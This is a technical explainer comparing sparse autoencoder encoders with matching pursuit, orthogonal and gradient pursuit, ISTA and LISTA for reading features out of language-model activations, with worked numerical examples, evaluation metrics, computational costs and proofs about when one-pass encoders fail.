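# Greedy sparse coding versus learned encoders for finding features inside AI models

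## Dictionaries, codes and the two ways of computing them

An activation is the list of numbers that a neural network holds at one layer for one token of text or one patch of an image. It has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small and 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B, two language models that interpretability researchers often study. Most individual entries have no meaning that a person could name. Sparse dictionary learning is now the standard method for trying to find meaningful parts. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called the dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for one recognizable property of the input. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) notes that researchers report finding directions in large language models that may relate to deception, bias and dangerous content.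 Whether the method reads activations correctly therefore matters to anyone who wants to audit a model for such things.

Given the dictionary and one activation, we still need to determine which directions are present. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this with a trained function, in one pass. Older methods solve a small optimization problem for every activation. Some are greedy, such as matching pursuit, which repeatedly adds the direction that best fits what is still unexplained. Others adjust all the coefficients together. The trained function and the optimization can give different results for the same activation, even when they use the same dictionary.

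### Features as directions

Most of this work follows *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) in assuming that a feature is a property of the input that the model represents as a direction in the space of activations. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. In word embeddings, for example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives the vector for "queen". Elhage and colleagues admit that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily. Their working definition is a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron.

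Real networks seem to have more features than neurons. A space has only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so a network can represent many extra features if their directions overlap somewhat. This arrangement, called superposition, causes interference, meaning that when one feature is present, a readout along any overlapping direction also picks up a little signal.

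A network can store more features than it has dimensions with little interference if the features are rarely present together. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions and varied how often the features occurred. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

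How well features can be recovered from such a representation depends on the readout method. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features stored in a single number h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature equals 1 with probability p and is otherwise 0. Under a simple nonlinear rule, a positive h means the first feature is present and a negative h means the second is. The rule fails only when both are present and cancel, which happens with probability p². For p = 0.05, it accounts for about 95% of each feature's variance, and the share approaches 100% as the features become rarer. The best linear readout accounts for exactly half, however rare the features are.

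Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that a concept can be linearly represented without being linearly accessible. They estimate that when 100 of a million possible concepts are present at once, nonlinear recovery needs roughly 920 dimensions and linear recovery roughly 20,000. A typical transformer layer has 4,096 dimensions, which by these estimates is enough for nonlinear recovery but not for linear recovery.

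The assumption of one direction per feature is open to question. Shi and colleagues report that some models represent days of the week and months of the year as circles in a plane, and a circle is awkward to describe with single directions.

### One equation with two unknowns

If the picture holds, an activation x is approximately Dz. The columns of the matrix D are the dictionary's directions, called atoms, and usually have length one. The vector z, called the code, has one coefficient for each atom, and nearly all of them are zero. D has many more atoms than x has dimensions.

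Neither D nor z is known in advance. Researchers learn D once per layer from a whole collection of activations. They find z separately for each activation, taking D as given, and call this step sparse inference. The two steps depend on each other, because learning improves the dictionary using codes that are themselves computed from the dictionary. If a study changes the inference method and also retrains the dictionary, readers cannot tell which change made the difference. Any comparison of methods should therefore first establish whether the dictionary stayed fixed.

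With more atoms than dimensions, infinitely many codes reproduce the same activation, and only a preference for sparse ones narrows the choice. The classical sparse coding objective expresses that preference as a penalty. For each activation, find the z that minimizes

‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The other term adds up the absolute values of the coefficients, and the constant λ sets how heavily sparsity is weighted. A common alternative drops the penalty and allows at most k nonzero coefficients. Dictionary learning alternates between solving for the codes with D fixed and adjusting D with the codes fixed. The second step limits the length of the atoms, because long atoms would make the coefficients artificially small.

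A small example shows what the penalty does. Three atoms of length one, a, b and c, lie in a plane at angles of 0°, 60° and 120°, so b = a + c. An activation equal to b can be reconstructed exactly with one unit of b, or with one unit each of a and c. With λ = 0.2, the objective is 0.2 for the first code and 0.4 for the second, so the single atom is better. Penalties on size always shrink coefficients, however, and the objective is lowest, at 0.19, with 0.9 units of b. Reducing the coefficient from 1 to 0.9 lowers the penalty by 0.02 and adds only 0.01 of squared error.

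### From solving to predicting

Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced sparse coding in 1996, in a study of natural images and the simple cells of the visual cortex. The method reached transformers, the networks behind today's language models, in 2021, when Yun, Chen and colleagues, including Olshausen, published *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. They learned one dictionary for all twelve layers of the language model BERT. They computed the codes with FISTA, an iterative, non-greedy algorithm that adjusts all coefficients at once under the penalty above, and retrained the dictionary between rounds. One atom responded to "left" as a verb ("he left the house"). A classifier that used only this atom's coefficient distinguished the verb from other uses of the word with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy explained below) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT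 fine-tuned to label parts of speech.

FISTA needed up to 1,000 steps for each batch of 200 word vectors, which is tolerable for BERT. But the larger SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection, were each trained on 8 billion tokens. At 1,000 steps per activation, one training run of that size would take 8 trillion updates.

In 2023 two groups, one led by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and the other by Hoagy Cunningham, trained SAEs on language models, and most of the field followed them. SAEs were attractive partly because they were fast, and partly because of the argument that a more powerful solver might find features that the model itself cannot use. Dictionaries quickly grew larger. Shi and colleagues list one of 16 million atoms for GPT-4 and one of 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 12 million of which were in use. Researchers chose these dictionary sizes, so they are not counts of the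 features in either model.

An SAE replaces the search for z with a formula. Its encoder multiplies the activation by a learned matrix U, adds a bias and applies a nonlinear function σ:

z = σ(Ux + b)

The decoder is the dictionary, which turns z back into an approximation of x. Training adjusts the encoder and dictionary together to reduce the reconstruction error, with a penalty or a hard limit to keep z sparse. Each entry of z is called a latent, and it is said to fire when it is not zero.

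The main types of SAE differ in σ. In the three-atom example, suppose the rows of U are the atoms. An activation equal to b then gives the values 0.5, 1 and 0.5 before σ is applied, because b overlaps with both its neighbors.

- ReLU, the original choice, sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest alone. Without a bias all three latents fire. A bias of −0.5 silences the two wrong ones but also halves the right one.
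- JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold and passes values above it unchanged. With a threshold of 0.6 it returns exactly one unit of b.
- TopK keeps the k largest values for each activation and zeroes the others. With k = 1 it also returns one unit of b.
- BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of activations, so that a complicated activation can use more latents than a simple one. After training, a fixed threshold usually takes over from the batch.

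Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* that ReLU, JumpReLU and fixed-threshold BatchTopK compute each latent from a single projection of the activation, without regard to the other latents. With TopK, whether a latent fires depends on how it ranks against all the others. This difference matters for the proofs about encoders.

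Encoders of this kind perform amortized inference, which means that computation done once, during training, replaces optimization that would otherwise be repeated for every input. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) reports the time saved with a different kind of autoencoder. A trained encoder handled a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

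### What amortization can cost

The encoder uses the same weights for every input, and they may suit some inputs badly. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured the resulting loss in variational autoencoders, whose encoders output a probability distribution instead of a sparse code. They optimized the distribution separately for each datapoint and compared the resulting value of the training objective with the encoder's. The difference, called the amortization gap, was 1.34 nats (a unit of log-likelihood) on images of handwritten digits, about half of the total shortfall. On small color photographs it was 37.5 nats out of 52. A larger encoder narrowed the gap on the simpler image sets but did not close it.

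The definition carries over directly to sparse coding. For fixed x, D and λ, the amortization gap is the objective's value at the encoder's code minus the lowest value any code can reach.

A ReLU encoder for the earlier three atoms could double each overlap and subtract 1.1. When one atom is present alone at strength 1, the encoder outputs 0.9 for that atom and zero for the others. This is the best possible code, so the gap is zero. When a and b occur together, each at strength 1, the encoder counts the part they share twice and outputs 1.9 for both, where the best code has 0.93. The objective is then 3.19, while the minimum is 0.39. Different weights would do better on this input but worse on the single atoms.

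Some papers also use the term more loosely. Barin-Pacela and colleagues apply it to the difference in how well two methods recover the true code, meaning the features that were actually present. O'Neill and colleagues define the gap by comparison with optimal codes, but their proof counts any failure to recover the true code as a gap. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, stay closer to the original sense and treat the gap as what is lost by approximating the optimization.

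A code can have the lowest possible objective and contain none of the true features. Suppose the model had activated a and c, one unit each. Their sum is b, so the code with the lowest objective is still 0.9 units of b. A perfect optimizer would return that code and have an amortization gap of zero, but it would miss both true features and report one that was absent. A small gap in the objective is evidence about features only if the dictionary is right and no atom closely matches a sum of other atoms.

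### How researchers score a code

L0 is the average number of latents that fire per activation. It is easy to count for SAEs, which output exact zeros, but harder to define for some iterative methods. O'Neill and colleagues trained a dictionary on GPT-2 with the locally competitive algorithm, which is iterative but not greedy, and found that none of the coefficients was exactly zero. When they ignored coefficients below 0.00001, L0 was about 18.6, a figure that depends on the cutoff.

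Variance explained measures reconstruction as one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the total variance of the activations, so a perfect score is 1. Normalized error is usually that ratio itself, so a perfect score is 0. The SAE in the GPT-2 experiment had a dictionary of 16,896 atoms and reached a normalized error of 0.061 at an L0 of about 36. Error and L0 are hard to interpret separately, because almost any method reconstructs better when it can use more atoms per activation.

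On synthetic data, experimenters know the true features and can check whether a method finds them. To compute the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), they pair each learned feature with a true one so as to maximize total agreement, then average the agreement over the pairs. Studies measure agreement differently. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses the absolute cosine between a learned atom and a true direction, which measures the quality of the dictionary only. O'Neill and colleagues also correlate the learned coefficients with the true ones, which measures the quality of the codes. A method can do well on one measure and poorly on the other, so readers need to know which was used to interpret an MCC.

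F1 scores a latent as a detector of a feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings where the feature was present, recall is the share of the feature's appearances where the latent fired, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Recall matters most in an audit, because low recall means missed features. F1 is also used in automated interpretability tests, where one language model describes a latent in words and another uses the description to predict when the latent fires. In those tests, a high F1 shows that the description fits the latent, but it doesn't show that the latent catches every case of the concept.

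Real models come without a list of true features to check a dictionary against, so researchers usually use sparse probing instead. They take text with known labels, such as the topic of a news story, and train a simple classifier to predict the labels from only a few latents. Vafaii and colleagues used one or five latents and averaged the results over 113 tasks. Good performance with a single latent suggests that the dictionary has isolated the concept, but it does not show that the model uses that latent's direction. Shi and colleagues therefore place successful probes near the bottom of their scale of evidence, well below experiments that alter a feature and observe a change in the model's behavior.

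## How each method chooses which features are present

An activation from a mid-sized language model might have 2,048 entries, with a dictionary of 16,384 atoms and a code that can use up to 64 of them, sizes used in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026). Ordinary least squares gives the best coefficients for any one pick of 64 atoms, but there are more than 10¹⁸⁰ possible picks, too many to try them all. *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions* (Davis, Mallat and Zhang, 1994) notes that finding the best pick is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The methods below are all shortcuts, and they fail on different inputs.

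### Matching pursuit

Mallat and Zhang (1993) introduced the basic greedy method for breaking signals into simple waveforms, called atoms, in *Matching pursuits with time-frequency dictionaries*. For atoms of length one, the method works as follows.

1. Set the residual equal to the activation and every coefficient to zero.
2. Score each atom by its inner product with the residual (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results).
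3. Take the atom with the largest score and add that score to its coefficient.
4. Subtract the score times the atom from the residual.
5. Go back to step 2, unless the steps have reached a set limit or the residual is small enough.

The score is the amount of the atom to subtract to shrink the residual most. Subtracting that amount reduces the residual's squared length by the square of the score, so the atom with the largest score reduces the error most at that step, and the error never rises from one step to the next. A step limit sets the same maximum number of atoms for every activation, whereas an error threshold lets a complicated activation use more atoms than a simple one.

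Mallat and Zhang's signals could contain negative amounts of a waveform, so their original method picks the waveform whose score has the largest absolute value. Coefficients in an SAE are normally positive, so in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) pick the feature with the largest signed score in their MP-SAE, an autoencoder that uses matching pursuit steps as its encoder. This change affects whether the method can correct a mistake.

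Matching pursuit may also pick the same atom several times. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) describes this as a drawback because it can lead to many steps. With a limit of 64 steps, repeated picks also result in fewer than 64 firing latents.

### Explaining away

Take three atoms in three dimensions:

d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0.8, 0.6, 0), d₃ = (0, 0, 1)

The activation is (1, 0, 0.5), which is one unit of d₁ plus half a unit of d₃. The simplest one-pass encoder uses the atoms as detectors. It scores d₁, d₂ and d₃ at 1, 0.8 and 0.5, so if it has two slots it keeps d₁ and d₂. But d₂ is absent from the activation and scores well only because it points in nearly the same direction as d₁. It takes the slot that should have gone to d₃.

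Matching pursuit starts from the same three scores and selects d₁ with a coefficient of 1. Subtracting d₁ leaves (0, 0, 0.5), so the scores become 0, 0 and 0.5. The second step selects d₃ with a coefficient of 0.5, which leaves a remainder of zero.

Once one atom accounts for part of the input, other atoms get no credit for that part, which researchers call explaining away. A simple encoder doesn't do this. *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* (Gregor and LeCun, 2010) gives the example of two image filters that detect edges at almost the same angle, both of which respond to a single edge.

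An SAE can do better than this, because its encoder has weights of its own and need not use the atoms as detectors. Consider an encoder with these rows:

(1, −4/3, 0), (0, 5/3, 0), (0, 0, 1)

It returns 1, 0 and 0.5 for the activation above, and the exact code for every other mixture of the three atoms. The row for d₁ is perpendicular to d₂ and d₃, so it gives zero for both. Such rows exist whenever there are no more atoms than dimensions and no atom is a mixture of the others. Matching pursuit therefore has no advantage over a well-trained encoder in this example.

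With a fourth atom, say d₄ = (1/3, 2/3, 2/3), a fixed-threshold detector for d₃ can no longer work at every strength. If the detector gave a positive value for another atom, enough of that atom would trigger it falsely. If it gave a negative value, enough of that atom would stop it from detecting d₃. The detector would therefore have to be perpendicular to d₁, d₂ and d₄, and in three dimensions only the zero vector is. The old row (0, 0, 1) gives 0.67 when d₄ is present alone at strength 1, but only 0.5 for the half unit of d₃ in the original activation, so any threshold high enough to ignore d₄ misses d₃. Other weights could handle these two inputs but would make errors on different ones. Matching pursuit gets both right, selecting d₄ in one step when d₄ is alone, and d₁ and then d₃ for the original activation.

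Real dictionaries have many times more atoms than dimensions, so some leakage between detectors is unavoidable. The next section gives proofs about how much leakage an encoder can tolerate and when a pursuit finds the right atoms.

### Getting the amounts right

Matching pursuit can find the right atoms but give them badly wrong coefficients. Suppose an activation contains one unit of d₁ and 0.99 units of d₂. Each atom's score includes 80% of the other atom's amount, so d₁ scores 1.792 and d₂ scores 1.790. Matching pursuit chooses d₁ first and gives it a coefficient of 1.79, which leaves only 0.36 for d₂. If the amount of d₂ rises to 1.01 units, d₂ has the slightly higher score and is chosen first, and the coefficients become 0.36 for d₁ and 1.81 for d₂. A 2% change in one feature nearly swaps the two coefficients. Davis and colleagues describe matching pursuits as chaotic maps, and this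 example gives some idea of why. How well a coefficient measures a feature's strength therefore depends partly on whether the method refits earlier coefficients after adding each atom.

*Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad, 1993) keeps matching pursuit's greedy choice of atoms but refits all the chosen coefficients by least squares after each pick. The refit leaves the residual perpendicular to every atom chosen so far, whereas plain matching pursuit guarantees this only for the latest one. Orthogonal matching pursuit therefore never picks an atom twice, and its coefficients always give the smallest squared error possible with the atoms chosen so far. The paper gives an example with two vectors in a plane in which the error of matching pursuit shrinks gradually without reaching zero, while the error of the orthogonal version reaches zero in two steps.

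The refit causes practical problems for SAE researchers. It can make a coefficient negative, so they need a variant that forbids this. Exact least-squares solvers also rely on matrix decompositions, which run poorly on the graphics processors (GPUs) used for language models. For these reasons Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* adopted gradient pursuit, an approximate refit built from ordinary matrix multiplications. Each step goes as follows:

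- Score all the atoms against the residual and add the one with the largest score to the chosen set.
- Treat the scores of the chosen atoms as a direction in which to move their coefficients. These scores are the downhill gradient of the error, so they need no extra calculation.
- Move all those coefficients together by the distance that reduces the error most, and set any that become negative to zero.

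For an input made of one unit of d₁ and 0.99 of d₂, gradient pursuit and matching pursuit both give coefficients of 1.79 and 0.36 after two steps. Gradient pursuit begins to correct them on the third step, when it lowers the d₁ coefficient to 1.51. More steps bring it closer to the exact refit.

*In Greedy Pursuit of New Directions* (Blumensath and Davies) compared the three methods on 1,000 random dictionaries, each with 256 atoms in 128 dimensions, using signals made from 64 atoms. Gradient pursuit reconstructed the signals better than matching pursuit and, for a wide range of code sizes, nearly as well as orthogonal matching pursuit. But random atoms overlap much less than d₁ and d₂ do, so the test gives little evidence about dictionaries with many near-duplicates.

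MP-SAE leaves out the refit. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), a companion paper from the same group, reports that MP-SAE's residuals are often nearly perpendicular to all the atoms picked so far, although the method guarantees this only for the most recent one. When they are, a refit would barely change the coefficients. But the paper observed this in dictionaries trained together with matching pursuit, and it may not hold for an ordinary SAE's dictionary.

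### Adjusting all the coefficients together

ISTA, short for iterative shrinkage and thresholding algorithm, makes no greedy picks. It minimizes the penalized objective from the previous section, ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, by repeating one update:

z ← shrink(z + ηDᵀ(x − Dz), ηλ/2)

The product Dᵀ(x − Dz) contains every atom's score against the current residual. ISTA changes each coefficient by a fraction η of its atom's score. The shrink operation then moves each coefficient toward zero by ηλ/2 and sets any coefficient smaller than that in magnitude to exactly zero. If η is small enough for the dictionary, repeated updates converge to the objective's minimum.

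On the original activation (1, 0, 0.5), with the atoms d₁, d₂ and d₃, λ = 0.2 and η = 0.5, the first ISTA update gives coefficients of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, so d₂ gets a large coefficient even though it is absent. The second update gives 0.54, 0.35 and 0.30. After that, d₂'s coefficient falls as d₁'s grows, reaching zero on the 21st update. The other two settle at 0.9 and 0.4, each 0.1 too low because of the penalty. Matching pursuit found the exact amounts in two steps. ISTA does more work, but it can reduce any atom's coefficient or remove the atom at any time.

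FISTA is a faster version of ISTA that adds momentum, which carries part of each change into the next update. Gregor and LeCun say it may still need several dozen updates to produce accurate codes, and they found coordinate descent faster. Coordinate descent resembles matching pursuit in that it changes one coefficient at a time, always the one that would move furthest. But it can return to any coefficient and set it back to zero, and it converges to the same optimum as ISTA.

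The first ISTA update, starting from zero, is itself a one-pass encoder, with the shrink operation as its nonlinearity. Explaining away comes from the later updates. This is easier to see in a rearranged form:

z ← shrink(Ex + Sz, θ), where E = ηDᵀ and S = I − ηDᵀD

The matrix S sets how much each atom's coefficient reduces the others. In the example, its entry linking d₁ and d₂ is −0.4, so each update subtracts 0.4 times the coefficient of d₁ from that of d₂.

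Gregor and LeCun turned this into a learned encoder called LISTA. They kept the form of the update, fixed the number of repetitions in advance, and trained E, S and θ on inputs paired with their optimal codes, computed by coordinate descent. A few trained updates can do better than the same number of ISTA updates because they only have to work on inputs like the training data. A companion encoder, built the same way from coordinate descent, matched the original algorithm's accuracy with a tenth of the computation. These gains are not guaranteed on inputs unlike the training data, and running LISTA for more steps than it was trained for won't necessarily bring it closer to the optimum.

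Amortized inference can include explaining away, in which one latent's value can reduce another's according to how much they overlap. LISTA includes steps that do this, but an ordinary SAE encoder does not. MP-SAE also has such steps, but it has no separate encoder weights and uses the dictionary both to score atoms and to rebuild the activation.

Researchers use the term "inference-time optimization" for both greedy and non-greedy methods. Google DeepMind uses it for gradient pursuit, a greedy method, run on the dictionary of a trained SAE. O'Neill and colleagues use it in their synthetic experiments for gradient descent on the penalized objective, which is not greedy.

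### When the first pick is wrong

A greedy method picks the atom that scores best at the current step, which can lead to a bad code. For example, the activation (1, 1, 0) is the sum of the atoms e₁ = (1, 0, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1, 0). If the dictionary also contains g = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), which lies roughly between them, the method picks g first because g scores 1.33 while e₁ and e₂ score 1 each.

Matching pursuit first takes 1.33 units of g, which leaves a residual of (0.11, 0.11, −0.44). Next it takes 0.11 units of e₁. With two slots, the result is a strong reading for g, which is absent, a faint one for e₁, which is fully present, and nothing for e₂. A third step adds 0.11 units of e₂. After that, no atom has a positive score, and because MP-SAE selects the largest signed score, it can never reduce g. The original version, which uses absolute values, could pick g again with a negative score,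 but the first correction would remove only 0.15 of the 1.33 units.

With two slots, a refit helps only slightly. Orthogonal matching pursuit returns 1.2 units of g and 0.2 of e₁, which lowers the squared error from 0.21 to 0.20 but still misses e₂. With a third slot, the method picks e₂, and the refit then gives one unit to each true atom and zero to g. So a refit can undo an early mistake, but only if there are slots to spare. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* recommends a more careful variant, which compares candidates by the error that would remain after refitting. This variant would make the same first pick here, since with a single atom there is nothing else to refit.

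ISTA does better on this input. With λ = 0.2, it converges to coefficients of 0.7 for each true atom and 0.3 for g, which should be zero. With λ = 0.02, the false coefficient falls to 0.03. This is one constructed case, and the penalty fails in others, such as the earlier example in which one atom equaled the sum of two others.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* lists the lack of global optimality as a limitation of MP-SAE and says the method may be brittle under extreme noise, although one-pass SAEs also failed in those conditions. Atoms like g, which resemble a sum of features that often occur together, are the ones that cause trouble in an audit.

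### The cost of a step

With 2,048 dimensions and 16,384 atoms, one SAE encoding takes about 34 million multiplications. Each step of matching pursuit takes about as many, because it scores every atom against the residual, so 64 steps take about 2.1 billion.

The other methods add to this in different ways. The table's counts for the pursuits come from Blumensath and Davies, and its counts for ISTA and FISTA follow from the update above.

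| Method | Greedy choice of atoms | Changes to earlier coefficients | Dictionary-sized multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass encoder | no | none | 1 in total |
| Matching pursuit | yes | only by picking an atom again | 1 per step |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | yes | exact refit of all chosen atoms | 1 per step, plus the refit |
| Gradient pursuit | yes | approximate refit of all chosen atoms | 2 per step |
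| ISTA and FISTA | no | all coefficients, every update | 2 per update |

A method that needs less computation per step can still need more in total. Pati and colleagues found that on one test signal, the orthogonal version needed three to eight times as much computation as plain matching pursuit to reach the same error. On another signal, made from three atoms, plain matching pursuit needed about 20 times as much computation as the orthogonal version, which finished in three steps.

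GPUs widen the speed difference between one-pass and iterative methods. They are fast because they do many calculations at once, but each step of a pursuit needs the residual from the step before. A GPU can still process many activations in parallel, but the steps for each activation must run in order. In Mendoza-Smith's tests on a single GPU, trained encoders processed about 1.8 million tokens per second, roughly 140 times as many as orthogonal matching pursuit, which processed about 13,000. At that speed, pursuit is practical for examining a chosen set of activations but much less so for monitoring a model in constant use, and it makes training an autoencoder far slower.

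Some of this computation is avoidable. When a pursuit subtracts an atom, every other atom's score changes by the coefficient times the overlap between the two atoms. A program that stores all the overlaps in advance can therefore update its scores with about 16,000 multiplications per step instead of 34 million. Coordinate descent already does this, but the published procedures for MP-SAE and gradient pursuit recompute every score. The table of overlaps takes about a gigabyte for 16,384 atoms, which a modern GPU can hold, but its size grows with the square of the number of atoms. For a dictionary of 16 million atoms, like the one for GPT-4, it would take about a petabyte.

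## What has been proved about one-pass and greedy inference

Most proofs about one-pass encoders show that an encoder must get some inputs wrong whatever its weights. The classical proofs about orthogonal matching pursuit give guarantees only when few features are present. Both kinds of proof usually concern the worst case and assume the true dictionary is known.

### Too few dimensions for an exact encoder

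O'Neill and colleagues proved that any one-pass encoder consisting of a matrix followed by ReLU must fail to recover some codes if there are more features than dimensions and two or more features can be present together. They assume that each activation is an exact sum of at most K out of N atoms, with K at least 2, and that any K features can occur together in any amounts. They also assume that the activation has M dimensions, which is fewer than N but enough for an ideal method to recover every code.

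The smallest case has three features in two dimensions, with at most two present. Let the atoms p, q and r lie in a plane, 120° apart. Any activation in the plane falls between two neighboring atoms, or on one of them, so it has exactly one code with at most two positive coefficients. An ideal method could therefore always find the right code. An encoder that uses the atoms as detectors gives these values for p, q and r:

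| Features present | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of p | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 of p and 1 of q | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1 of p and 0.4 of q | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |

A feature on its own comes back correctly. Two equal features halve each other, and a weak one next to a strong one disappears.

No other choice of weights works in every case. The latent for p must return 1 whether p is present alone or with q. Before ReLU, the features' contributions add up, so q must contribute zero to p's latent. The same holds for every pair, so each latent must respond only to its own feature. The three independent amounts would then reach the latents unchanged, which requires a linear map of rank 3. But the encoder receives only the two numbers in the activation, so the map has rank at most 2.

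ReLU doesn't help because it changes only negative values. O'Neill and colleagues note that the theorem also holds for encoders with a bias. By the same argument, JumpReLU and TopK can't give exact amounts either, since both leave the value of a firing latent unchanged.

The theorem does not establish how large the error is or how often the bad inputs occur. An encoder that was always within a thousandth of the right amounts would still count as failing. In an appendix, O'Neill and colleagues discuss earlier, more favorable-looking results on ReLU autoencoders by Rangamani and colleagues (2018) and Nguyen and colleagues (2019). Those results show that if the encoder's weights start close to the true dictionary and the codes are random, the encoder identifies the features present with high probability. The two sets of results are compatible because being right on most random codes is a weaker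 requirement than being exact on all of them.

The obstacle also disappears if the encoder has more than one layer, as in LISTA or a network with a hidden layer. So the theorem limits only the single-layer encoders that SAEs normally use.

It also doesn't apply when features never coincide. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved that an encoder using the atoms as detectors recovers every feature in the limit where features are so rare that only one is present at a time. They assume that no two atoms overlap positively. This is a strong assumption, because a space of d dimensions has room for at most 2d such directions, and the GPT-2 dictionary described earlier has 22 atoms per dimension.

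Cui and colleagues also give an example of features vanishing. With three atoms at 120° and amounts of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the encoder returns 0.3 for the first and nothing for the others. We can learn little from this example about the choice of inference method, though, because no method could detect the third feature from this activation. The three atoms sum to zero, so 0.3 of each cancels out, and the activation is identical to one made from 0.4 of the first and 0.2 of the second, which is what orthogonal matching pursuit would return.

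### Noise and the single projection

A one-pass encoder can be exact when there are no more atoms than dimensions and no noise, as in the earlier example with three atoms in three dimensions. With noise, the best available answer is a probability that each feature is present. Vafaii and colleagues proved that a one-pass encoder generally cannot compute this probability, even with only two atoms in two dimensions.

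In their model, each feature is independently present or absent with a fixed probability, and the activation x is the sum of the atoms present plus Gaussian noise. They prove that if a feature's atom overlaps with another atom without being parallel to it, no weights w, bias b and scalar function f make f(w·x + b) equal to the probability that the feature is present, given x, for every x (Proposition 4.1). A more complicated activation function would therefore not help.

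Their example is a wet lawn. Rain wets both the lawn and the roof, while a sprinkler wets only the lawn. Rain and the sprinkler each have a prior probability of 10%. The lawn reading is the same in both cases below. The iterative method is BeFOND, their non-greedy method, which has no trained encoder. They fitted the one-pass encoder numerically to be as accurate as possible on average.

| Roof reading | Cause | Exact probability | BeFOND | One-pass encoder |
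|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway between dry and wet | Rain | 29% | 23% | 22% |
| Halfway between dry and wet | Sprinkler | 29% | 23% | 14% |
| Wet | Rain | 96% | 97% | 96% |
| Wet | Sprinkler | 3% | 2% | 6% |

A wet roof makes rain likely, and rain explains the wet lawn, so the sprinkler becomes unlikely. How much the roof reading should count against the sprinkler depends on the rest of the evidence. A slightly wetter roof changes a lot when rain and the sprinkler are both plausible, but nothing when it is already clear whether it rained. In the proof, the direction in which the sprinkler's log-odds rise fastest is the sprinkler's atom plus some multiple of the rain atom, and the multiple varies with x. A function of a single projection always changes fastest along the same line, so it cannot match the log-odds everywhere.

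The proposition covers ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK with a fixed threshold. It doesn't cover TopK, whose latents compete to be active, so the proof leaves open whether TopK can give the right probabilities. Nobody has shown that it does, and it still cannot return exact amounts for every code.

Vafaii and colleagues also address the average case, which O'Neill and colleagues leave open. They prove that if BeFOND's inference runs for long enough with the correct dictionary and prior, its expected error is lower than that of the best possible single-projection encoder. In the lawn example, the error, measured as divergence from the exact probabilities, averages 0.0085 nats for BeFOND and 0.0216 nats for the encoder. The proof applies only to weak features. If all atoms have the same length and outnumber the dimensions, that length must be less than twice the standard deviation of the noise.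 With stronger features, the iteration can settle on one of several competing explanations.

These results do not directly support matching pursuit. BeFOND adjusts all its estimates together, and matching pursuit estimates only how much of each feature is present, not how likely the feature is to be present.

### How many dimensions a readout needs

Whether any method can recover a code depends first on whether two different codes can produce the same activation. The usual condition that excludes this is the restricted isometry property. A dictionary D has the property of order s if, for some δ below 1 and every code h with at most s nonzero coefficients,

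(1 − δ)‖h‖² ≤ ‖Dh‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖h‖²

This means D roughly preserves the length of sparse codes. The difference between two different codes with k atoms each has at most 2k atoms. If the property holds at order 2k, D cannot map that difference to zero, so the two codes produce different activations. Guarantees for particular algorithms usually require a smaller δ than this uniqueness result does.

Near-duplicate atoms make the condition harder to satisfy. For two atoms of length one with an overlap of 0.8, the code (1, −1) has squared length 2 but produces an activation of squared length 0.4, so δ is at least 0.8. If one atom equals the sum of two others, the condition fails at order 3 for every δ below 1. Random dictionaries satisfy the condition with high probability if they have enough dimensions, but trained dictionaries are not random, and checking the condition for a large dictionary is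 intractable.

The dimension counts quoted at the start of this report come from Barin-Pacela and colleagues, who take m = 1,000,000 concepts with k = 100 present at once. Using natural logarithms, the arithmetic is:

- **Nonlinear recovery:** k ln(m/k) = 100 × 9.21 ≈ 920 dimensions.
- **Linear recovery:** (k²/ln k) × ln(m/k) = (10,000/4.61) × 9.21 ≈ 20,000 dimensions.

Both formulas leave out a constant factor, so the figures show how the requirements grow with k and are not exact thresholds. In simulations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that nonlinear recovery began at about twice the number of dimensions given by the first formula. That would be 1,840 dimensions here, still well under the 4,096 of a typical transformer layer.

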